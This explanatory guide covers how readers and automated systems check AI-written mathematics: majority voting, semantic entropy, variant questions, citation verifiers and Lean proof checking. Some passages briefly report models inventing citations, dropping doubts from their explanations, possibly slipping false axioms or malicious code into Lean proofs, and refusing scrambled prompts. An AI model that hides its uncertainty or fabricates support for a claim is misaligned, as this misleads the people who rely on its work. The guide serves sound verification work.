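When a reader can see the model's working, doubt expressed there is the most useful of these signs because it points to a particular claim. The reader can search the working for "guess" or "stuck" in seconds, then find the same claim in the explanation and check whether the model has since proved it. The explanation may leave out the doubt. For example, "I'll guess that the odd case is similar" in the working can become "the odd case is similar" in the explanation.

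Hedges in the explanation and phrases like "by a standard result" at a key step deserve the same check. A reader comparing several attempts at the same problem can also be more wary of any with unusually long working.

A reader can learn little about whether a proof is correct from the length of the explanation, the quality of its prose or a confident tone. The same is true of any claim that experts have approved the result, unless it names a source that the reader can check. No step of the proof depends on such claims, so a reader can cross them out before checking it, and should do so before giving the proof to a model grader.

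## Inconsistent answers across similar problems

When the wording of an answer reveals little, a reader can ask the model for more answers and compare them. The reader can repeat the question, reword it or change its numbers, or ask a variant question that a correct method should help to solve. These tests catch different errors, as a small example shows:

> Of all the rolls of two dice in which at least one die shows a six, what share show two sixes?

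Two dice can land in 11 ways that include at least one six. Only one of these is a double six, so the probability of a double six, given at least one six, is 1/11. It is tempting but wrong to set aside the die that shows a six and give the other die a one in six chance of also showing a six.

| Test | Question | Correct method | Wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | Two dice, at least one six: how often two sixes? | 1/11 | 1/6 |
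| New wording | Two dice, at least one two: how often two twos? | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| New numbers | Two four-sided dice, at least one four: how often two fours? | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| Variant question | Two coins, at least one head: how often two heads? | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A model that always uses the wrong method gives the same answer to the first two questions, and 1/4 looks as plausible as 1/7. The coin question reveals the error because anyone can list the three cases (two heads, head and tail, tail and head) and see that the answer is 1/3. Repeating or rewording a question mostly catches errors that vary between attempts. A variant with a known answer can also catch a wrong method the model uses every time.

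### Asking the same question again

Each attempt needs a new conversation, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer. A long conversation can also make a model less accurate. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), open models of all sizes from 7 to 120 billion parameters did worse on the last problem when several unrelated problems were put in one prompt.

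The simplest way to combine the attempts is a majority vote, which researchers call *self-consistency*. With answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the vote picks

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb 1(a_i=a),$$

the answer that occurs most often. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method with the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones do.

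Suppose ten attempts at the dice question give "1/11" four times, "0.0909…" once, "one in eleven" once, "1/6" three times and "1/36" once. The first three are the same number, so the groups have six, three and one members, and 1/11 is the majority answer.

*Semantic entropy* measures how far the answers are spread over such groups. If $p$ is the share of answers in a group, then

$$H=-\sum p\log p=-(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.3+0.1\ln0.1)\approx0.90.$$

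H would be 0 if all ten answers were identical and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten were different. Counting the three forms of 1/11 as different answers would raise H to 1.42 and overstate the disagreement.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They tested older open models on factual questions and simple mathematical word problems, sampling ten answers to each question. Entropy across these groups was lower for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure that ignored meaning. They designed the method for errors that change with the random choices in sampling and warn that it doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently.

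A reader can compare the key steps of several attempts at a proof, even though there is no short answer to count. They can look for a lemma that appears in different forms, or that one attempt relies on and another contradicts.

### What agreement says about correctness

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. The table shows how often the majority answer was wrong on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The last two rows follow from Ding's figures.

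| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overall | 52% | 42% |
| Wrong when at least 80% of answers agreed | 48% | 28% |
| Wrong when fewer agreed | about 65% | about 62% |
| Likelihood ratio of low agreement | about 1.7 | about 2.3 |

Low agreement was therefore a modest warning sign, and high agreement from GPT-4.1 gave almost no reassurance. Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Correlations there ranged from 0.31 to 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. One likely reason is that wrong answers match by chance much less often when there are a thousand possible answers than when there are four choices, as on GPQA.

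A majority vote over many attempts makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 50%, the vote will almost always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems and found that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one and 66% for the other. Overall accuracy still rose by three or four percentage points, because voting helped a lot on a few problems.

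GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, and reasoning changes the pattern. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the open model Qwen3 with itself by switching its reasoning mode on and off. If $n$ attempts at a problem are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the answer $a$, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers coincide is

$$\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

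In the dice example, three of the four wrong answers are 1/6 and the other is 1/36, so the probability is 6/12, or one half. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning raised the average from 0.38 to 0.51 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The average rose in all ten comparisons across five sets of questions.

A reasoning model is therefore more likely to repeat its mistakes, but it also makes fewer of them. The share of problems on which most attempts were wrong fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting gained about a quarter of the accuracy still available on MATH-500 in either mode.

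Asking a model even more times rarely corrects a wrong majority answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models each of 150 competition questions 16 times. The majority answer was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 attempts only 43% of the time.

They then took eight further attempts and replaced the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning by the same model almost never changed the result. It worked better to have the model write programs to solve the problem and run them on a computer. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and replaced no correct ones. The experiment doesn't show why, but writing a program makes the model approach the problem differently, and the computer does the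 arithmetic.

### New wording and new numbers

A reader can reword a problem by renaming the variables, reordering the facts or moving the problem into another setting. The answer must stay the same. New numbers usually change the answer, so the reader should choose numbers small enough to work out the new answer by hand.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) adds expert-written edits that exploit unstated conventions, and versions with no solution. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) gives a rule for scoring such tests. For a problem that a model always solves, the rule uses the kind of rewrite that lowers accuracy most. The model's success is "robust" if accuracy drops by at most 10 percentage points and "spurious" if it drops by 25 or more. A model that succeeds 95% of the time after renaming, but only 70% after someone adds a distracting sentence, counts as spurious on that problem.

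*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made this kind of test well known by turning school word problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), adding a single clause that merely seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%. An invented example of such a clause:

> A farm sells 40 eggs on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, six of which are small. How many eggs does it sell?

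The answer is 70, but a model that has learned to use every number may subtract the six.

Later models lost less accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that produce five new versions of each of 115 competition problems. They adjusted the numbers by hand to keep the difficulty the same.

| Model | Original problems right | New versions right | All five versions right |
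|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 92.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.0% | 48.4% | 20.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 solved all five versions of 85% of the problems. If its errors had been random, that figure would have been only about 68% ($0.925^5$), so they clustered on particular problems. On seven of the 115 problems, it solved the original but at most one of the five new versions. This looks like memorisation, but six other models, from o3-mini down to the much weaker Gemma 2, also had exactly seven such problems. The questions or the exact-match grading may therefore explain some of these failures.

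Results from 2026 show small drops for strong models. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 altered GSM-Symbolic problems, and its answers went from right to wrong on 1.8% of them. Writing code did not make it more stable. Golikov and colleagues scrambled AIME problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the words or writing the letters in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well, while open models lost up to 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost points because it refused many of the scrambled prompts.

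Rewording an easy problem will therefore seldom change a strong model's answer, but it is still worth trying where the form of the question may influence the result. When Ding shuffled the four options in 48 science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. Asking each question fifty times with the options in one order would not have revealed this.

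### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses variant questions to score solutions to hard problems. If a solution is correct, its method should help a model answer related questions whose answers are already known. The score, called *consequence-based utility*, measures how much it helps, so nobody has to check the solution itself.

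A prompt contains the original question Q, a candidate solution C and one neighbouring question Q\*. A model attempts Q\* a number of times, T, and a program checks the answers. The score is the share of correct attempts over all neighbouring questions:

$$\hat U(C)=\frac{1}{|N(Q)|\,T}\sum_{Q^*\in N(Q)}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}v(Q^*,\tilde C_t).$$

Here $N(Q)$ is the set of neighbouring questions, $|N(Q)|$ is their number, $\tilde C_t$ is the model's attempt number t, and v is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise. With two neighbouring questions and eight attempts at each, a candidate that leads to six correct answers to the first and five to the second scores 11/16, or 0.69. A candidate that leads to only three correct answers in total scores 3/16, or 0.19.

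One of the team's problems shows how a similar question with a known answer can expose a wrong method. The problem asks for the sum of the coefficients of a certain square in an algebra built from the symmetry group $D_8$. The element being squared is the algebra's identity, so squaring leaves it unchanged and the answer is the number of its terms, 11,504. A wrong solution gets this far but then counts another kind of object instead of the terms and answers 170. A model that follows this solution is likely to make the same mistake on the neighbouring question, which replaces $D_8$ with another group, $E_7$, and has a known answer.

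Experts wrote the 192 problems in the test set, 70 originals and 122 variants, with at most two variants for each original. They tried to make each variant straightforward for anyone who understands the original, and slightly easier where possible. Leading models solved only 7% to 47% of the problems. Each original came with its author's solution and nine solutions by models, four correct and five wrong. Reviewers checked the derivations as well as the final answers.

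Son and colleagues compared their score with two kinds of automatic grader. A *judge* is a general language model that reads a solution and rates it from 1 to 10. A *reward model* is trained specifically to rate answers, and some write a short critique first. The judges and the utility method each used 64 runs and similar amounts of text, so neither had a computing advantage.

| Model | Top-ranked solution correct: judge | Top-ranked solution correct: utility | Correct solution outscores wrong one: judge | Correct solution outscores wrong one: utility |
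|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

The best reward model ranked the correct solution above the wrong one 67.9% of the time. Two simpler models, which ran only once per solution, did so 34% and 21% of the time, meaning they usually ranked the wrong one higher.

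The gain was largest on the human experts' solutions, which were often terse. As a judge, gpt-oss-120b rated the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of problems. With utility scores, this rose to 83%. Utility scores also still separated correct solutions from wrong ones on the hardest questions, where the judges' ratings became much less informative.

A high utility score is stronger evidence that a solution is correct than a low score is that it is wrong. With Qwen3-235B, 52% of the correct model-written solutions scored above the average for their question, compared with 8% to 14% of wrong solutions across the four models. A high score was therefore at least 3.7 times as common among correct solutions. But 48% of the correct solutions scored low, so a low score was less than twice as common among wrong solutions as among correct ones. When the same model rated solutions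 as a judge, low ratings were the stronger evidence. It rated 90% of the correct solutions and 53% of the wrong ones above average, so a low rating was 4.7 times as common among wrong solutions, while a high rating was only weak evidence that a solution was correct.

### Which errors the score caught

To find out what the judges had missed, the team examined 112 wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b had rated above average as a judge but below average by utility. GPT-5 Pro labelled the faults and a mathematics PhD student confirmed them. A solution could have several:

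- **Missing steps that a reader could not reconstruct:** 80 solutions (71%).
- **Incorrect reasoning:** 77 solutions (69%).
- **A key claim that rests mainly on a named or "known" result:** 35 solutions (31%).

The team also labelled solutions that chose one reading of an ambiguous question without saying so. In an example of incorrect reasoning, a solution counts the trees (networks without loops) on n labelled points by adding point n to a smaller tree in one of two ways. Both ways give the new point only one or two neighbours, so the solution misses the tree in which point 4 is joined to points 1, 2 and 3.

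Vagueness and unsupported premises are therefore common among the errors that a judge overlooks and a variant question exposes, probably because a solution missing its key step contains little that helps solve another problem. These percentages don't describe wrong solutions in general, because the team selected cases in which the two methods disagreed.

The method needs neighbouring questions of the right difficulty. If they are too easy, the model answers them correctly whichever solution it is shown, and if they are too hard, no solution helps. On a set of contest problems, gpt-oss-20b's top-ranked solution was correct 94% of the time when the model judged the solutions and 86% when utility scores ranked them. On two sets of graduate-level questions generated from research papers, switching from judging to utility scores raised the rate from 43% to 79% and from 45% to 72%. The team accepted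 reference answers for those two sets when three models agreed on them, so these figures are less certain than those for the expert-written problems.

A solution with a sound method but an error in its last line may also get a high score, since the error doesn't affect the method. A reader can try a simple version of this test by hand by asking the model a similar question with a known answer several times, with and without the solution in the prompt. If the model's answers are worse with the solution, the solution's method needs checking.

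### Why errors repeat

Repeated attempts come from the same model, so they share whatever it learned in training. Sampling varies the text only where several continuations are reasonably probable. If training has made a false premise appear in 95% of attempts, ten attempts will all contain it about 60% of the time, and a majority vote will almost certainly be wrong. This would explain why Gemini gave the same wrong answer to Hairer's question in all three runs. Random arithmetic errors, by contrast, tend to produce scattered answers that a vote can discard.

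In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy ranked a correct answer ahead of a wrong one 88% of the time when the wrong answers varied, but 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when they did not. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent ones.

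A second model may not share the error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But other comparisons found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Ding found 15 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance.

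Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts alone, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%, so the second model catches 63% of the first one's mistakes instead of 90%.

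Pairing models from different developers did little to help. When the team read verdicts from the models' internal activations, these pairs had a lower error correlation (0.26 instead of 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The second model's accuracy matters at least as much as who developed it.

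Adding more models to a vote also has a limit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among their answers could be right more than 94.8% of the time. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would be wrong on only about 2%. Some of the 17 may have faulty reference answers, since half of the problems that the best models on MathArena failed to solve turned out to be flawed.

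A contradiction can reveal a shared error even when nobody knows the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If it accepts only the false claim, its answers are consistent and the check misses the error. To check a theorem, a reader can ask for a proof in one conversation and a disproof in another. If the model gives both, at least one is invalid.

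### When inconsistency is harmless

A small change can make a problem much harder. The smallest solution of $x^2-60y^2=1$ in positive whole numbers is x = 31, y = 4. Changing 60 to 61 makes the smallest solution x = 1,766,319,049, y = 226,153,980. A model that solves the first equation and fails on the second may have used a correct method but made a mistake in the harder arithmetic. Golikov and colleagues make the same objection to tests that change a problem's numbers, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the reasoning or the calculation failed.

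Different answers can also all be right. GPT-5 gave two different constants for Nourdin's theorem, and both bounds were true. Answers may also differ because the question is ambiguous and the model interprets it differently on different attempts.

When two answers to the same question conflict, a reader can compare the derivations and check the first step where they differ. If the model fails only on a variant of the question, and that variant is easier, the failure suggests that the method is wrong or that the model didn't apply it. Failure on a harder variant is little evidence about the original solution.

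## Checking citations and proofs by machine

By 2026, several systems built for research mathematics could automatically check for the faults that the four signs indicate. In some, one model call checks the citations and steps that another wrote. Others use a proof assistant such as Lean.

### Three checks of a citation

A citation can fail in three ways, each of which needs its own check. An invented example:

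> The positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … have a finite sum. By Theorem 12 of Smith's *Infinite Series*, n·aₙ therefore tends to 0.

- **Does the work exist?** A search for the book answers this in seconds. It would have exposed the paper that a model invented for Blumberg's question in the first First Proof test.
- **Does the work contain the statement?** The reader has to open the book at Theorem 12. This check would have exposed the "Quoted Theorem" in ChatGPT's solution to Guth's problem.
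- **Do the statement's conditions hold here?** The reader has to understand both the theorem and the proof that uses it. This check would have caught the doubling rule for Euler characteristics, which models applied to infinite spaces.

Suppose the book exists and Theorem 12 is true, but only for decreasing sequences. The citation then passes the first two checks but fails the third, because the numbers in the example need not decrease. For instance, let aₙ be 1/n when n is a square and 1/n² otherwise. The terms at the squares are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the whole sum is finite, but n·aₙ equals 1 at every square.

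In the proof for decreasing sequences, each of the $n$ terms from $a_{n+1}$ to $a_{2n}$ is at least $a_{2n}$ because the sequence is decreasing. So $n\,a_{2n}$ is at most their sum, which tends to 0. Without the condition, $a_{2n}$ could be larger than all the terms before it.

### QED's citation verifier

The open-source system *QED* automates all three checks. Its developers found faults in a "high percentage" of the citations that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 wrote in research-level proofs, but give no figure. The models invented theorem numbers and web addresses, credited results to the wrong people and cited real sources for statements those sources do not contain.

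In QED, the model that writes the proof must give each cited result in a fixed format: the exact statement, the title, authors and location of the source, and an argument that the conditions hold. A separate model call, which sees the problem and the proof but not the first model's working, then goes through five steps:

1. Open the web address of the source.
2. Compare the title and authors.
3. Find the statement at the given location.
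4. Compare the quoted statement with the source word for word.
5. Confirm that the proof applies the result correctly and that every condition holds.

The first two steps show that the cited work exists, the next two show that it contains the statement, and the last shows that the theorem's conditions hold. The proof must also come with an outline that lists each condition of a cited theorem as a separate goal, so that a missing condition leaves a visible gap.

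QED treats vagueness similarly. The writing model has to mark every nontrivial original step and explain it in full, without words such as "clearly" or "straightforward". The verifier rejects vague wording in the marked steps and looks for difficult steps that were left unmarked. Line-by-line checking starts only after the citations, outline and problem statement have passed their own checks, because a model that had to check everything at once tended to miss important faults.

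The evidence for the citation verifier itself is thin. The developers removed parts of the system on two probability problems that the full system had solved, and describe what happened without counting errors:

| Part removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Citation format | Some attempts misstated a theorem and applied it wrongly; others applied one correctly but explained too little |
| Citation verifier | One attempt based a key step on a theorem found only in unpublished notes |
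| Marks on difficult steps | The model proved the easier lower bound and only sketched the harder upper bound |

With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, the whole QED system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts later agreed with all 17 acceptances. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If each accepted proof independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, there would still be about a 17% chance that all 17 were right. Experts did not systematically review the 197 rejected proofs, so nobody knows how many of them were correct.

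### ProofCouncil's critics

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that did best in First Proof's second test. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it, round after round. The critic remembers earlier rounds, but the system replaces it with a fresh copy every three rounds. When a critic with a memory accepts a proof, a fresh critic has to accept it too.

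The "council" in the name consists of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of GPT-5.5 Pro. Its members suggest approaches when the author is stuck, but are instructed not to act as a second critic. The same model therefore writes and judges each proof, and copies of one model can share errors. Another agent runs computer algebra and found counterexamples to several claims in drafts.

Three problems from the second First Proof test show how well the critics worked:

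| Problem | Critics' verdict | Referees' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The critic with a memory accepted seven drafts; fresh critics rejected all seven | Major revisions |
| 8 | Accepted | Rejected: the cited sources do not support a central claim |
| 3 | Rejected at every stage | Correct, with minor revisions |

A critic that had followed the proof of Problem 10 through several rounds became too lenient, but on Problem 3 the critics were stricter than the referees.

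The error on Problem 8 is more worrying, because the critics had instructions to look up every cited result on the web. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the solution to GPT-5.5 Pro again. The model partly identified the weak point but misjudged how much work was missing there and recommended only minor revisions. It changed this to major revisions after seeing the human solution, and after reading the referees' reports it agreed that the claim was unproved. The last change means little, since the reports contained the answer.

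The team also tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers, at roughly $213 per attempt. Of the 21 outputs that the researchers reviewed, five were complete solutions and two more were promising. No reviewer found a false proof among the claimed solutions, but two outputs solved an easier version of the problem. A critic is unlikely to catch this because it interprets the problem the same way as the author.

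### What a proof assistant adds

In a proof assistant, a citation is a name that refers to one exact statement in a library, such as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. If a proof uses a name that is in neither the library nor the proof's own files, Lean stops with an error such as "unknown identifier". ChatGPT's "standard Howe-vector existence result" could not have passed this check, because Mathlib does not contain the result ChatGPT claimed.

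Lean also checks that a theorem's conditions hold. For example, the theorem `Nat.sub_add_cancel` says that n − m + m = n for natural numbers, provided that m ≤ n. The theorem needs this condition because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and adding 5 gives 5 instead of 3. Lean rejects any proof that uses the theorem without supplying a proof of m ≤ n. Lean thus makes all three citation checks for every result that a proof uses.

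How often do models invent names in Lean? Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-ProofBench*, tested models on 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral exams. The best model, GPT-5.5, proved 16% of the first half and 5% of the second within eight attempts. The team then sorted a sample of failed proofs by type of error:

| Model | Wrong library names or incomplete proofs, undergraduate | The same, doctoral |
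|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 80 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82 | 62 |

Some of the wrong names in these counts belong to real theorems, with a prefix left out, so the model invented fewer theorems than the counts suggest. Lean rejected all of these proofs, but a reader could have missed a similar gap in ordinary prose.

A failed Lean proof is weak evidence that the mathematics is wrong. Pu and colleagues also asked for ordinary written proofs of the same theorems and used GPT-5.5 to grade them. GLM-5.1 wrote correct proofs for 90 of the 100 undergraduate theorems and 75 of the 100 doctoral ones. In Lean, it proved one undergraduate theorem and no doctoral ones, even with 32 attempts at each. It could often write a correct proof in ordinary prose but not in Lean.

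Newer models are much better at this. In August 2026 Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can formalise their own papers.

### Added axioms and unproved steps

In February 2026, shortly before the First Proof team revealed its answers, Tao warned that a Lean proof can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. The proof might add its own axioms or contain malicious code, or the formal statement of the theorem might contain a subtle error.

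An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference gives a two-line example in which a false axiom proves that 2 = 5. A model could declare the Howe-vector claim as an axiom, and the rest of its proof might then compile. The axiom would still be an unsupported premise, but it would be much easier to find than one in an informal proof, because the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. An ordinary proof needs at most three standard axioms.

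The same command reveals the placeholder `sorry`, which lets a file compile with a step unproved. A participant in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), recalled that some published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were invalid because they contained `sorry`. A bug in an old version of Lean had inserted it without a warning when a search command failed. Listing the axioms would have exposed the placeholder.

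The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. It recommends checks of increasing strength:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Compile the file without errors or warnings | Catches invented names, invalid steps and gaps in the theorem's own proof |
| List the axioms | Catches added axioms, and gaps in earlier results that the proof uses |
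| Recheck the stored proof with `lean4checker` | Catches code that slips in theorems without checking them |
| Compare with a trusted statement using `comparator` | Catches a proof of a different theorem, and code that alters how Lean reads the statement |

Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check, can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the discovery of such bugs in 2026, when AI models had become good at finding them. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless somebody asked it to. The remedy is to run several independent checkers, some of which have been proved correct. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

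### A mis-stated theorem that is trivially true

No checker can tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is a flawed attempt to state it in Lean:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) (h2 : n > 2) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime) → p + q = n
```

The last line means that there are numbers p and q such that *if* both are prime, *then* they add up to n. Choosing p = q = 0 proves this, because zero is not prime, so the "if" part is false and the whole implication is true, whatever n is. Lean accepts this proof without added axioms or `sorry`, but it proves nothing about sums of primes. The correct statement has ∧ ("and") in place of the arrow →.

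A good way to catch this kind of error is to test the formal statement on a case where the intended claim is false. The number 11 is not the sum of two primes, since one of them would have to be 2 and the other 9. The flawed formula still holds for n = 11, so it cannot express the intended claim. For each theorem, Pu and colleagues had three further experts translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, and at least two had to approve it.

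People also misstate problems. Tao notes that the original wording of Erdős's problem 728 allowed unwanted "trivial" solutions. One of QED's correct solutions covered only a degenerate case, because the experts had made the conditions in their question too weak. After they strengthened the conditions, QED solved the intended problem.

A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean blog post, warns that nobody had yet systematically tested this code. A passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon says that in about 38 of 290 cases (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For the paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem from 1960, the main result in the Lean code is only a corollary in the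 paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw it alongside the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

### Definitions missing from the library

A theorem can be stated in Lean only if its terms have formal definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had examined. Many research topics lack these definitions. In the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems in Lean, needed more than 4,000 lines of material that Mathlib did not yet have.

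If a proof depends on an earlier theorem that has not been formalised, one option is to assume that theorem as an axiom. Rute accepts this for an important result that is too hard to formalise, but warns that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The other option is to formalise the missing theory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model did this for Fermat's Last Theorem, formalising large parts of modern number theory in the process.

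New definitions can also be mis-stated, and an error in one affects every theorem that uses it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warn that a poorly run one would probably do "lasting damage" (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026).

### An order of checks for one page

Suppose that a model has written this invented page:

> **Question.** The positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … have a finite sum. Must n·aₙ tend to 0?
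>
> **Answer.** Yes. For aₙ = 1/n² the product is 1/n, and for aₙ = 1/2ⁿ it is n/2ⁿ. Both tend to 0. The general case is Theorem 12 of Smith's *Infinite Series*.

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive. As before, Theorem 12 covers only decreasing sequences.

| Check | Error it catches | Result for this page |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the claim with the question | A changed or easier problem | No fault |
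| 2. Test units, limiting cases and awkward examples | A false formula or general claim | The sequence with 1/n at the squares disproves the answer |
| 3. Search for the cited work | An invented source | The book exists |
| 4. Find the cited statement | An invented or misquoted theorem | Theorem 12 is about n·aₙ, but begins "Let a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ …" |
| 5. Compare the conditions with the question | A real theorem used where it does not apply | The question does not say that the numbers decrease |
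| 6. Give the page to a fresh model with instructions to be sceptical | Gaps and invalid steps | The model should report the missing condition, but may share the author's mistake |
| 7. Formalise the proof in Lean and list the axioms | Any invalid step or hidden assumption | Lean rejects the proof, because nothing shows that the numbers decrease |
| 8. Ask an expert to read the formal statement, new definitions and any steps not formalised | A theorem that does not mean what it should | Not needed |

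The second check finds the error in a minute, but only if the reader tries a sequence that doesn't steadily decrease. The page's own examples, 1/n² and 1/2ⁿ, both decrease, and so do most sequences that come to mind first. A reader who tried only those would not find the error until the fourth or fifth check, when they looked in the book.

A reader can sometimes repair an answer that fails a check without starting again. If the question had said that the numbers decrease, the answer would be right and the citation would support it. If the book did not exist, the reader could look for another source or prove the theorem directly, which takes a few lines. In longer work, it makes sense to apply checks 3 to 5 first to the citations the conclusion depends on.

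The later checks take more work, but they reduce what a person has to read. If the seventh check succeeds, an expert can skip the formal proof, however long it is, and concentrate on the statement and any new definitions.
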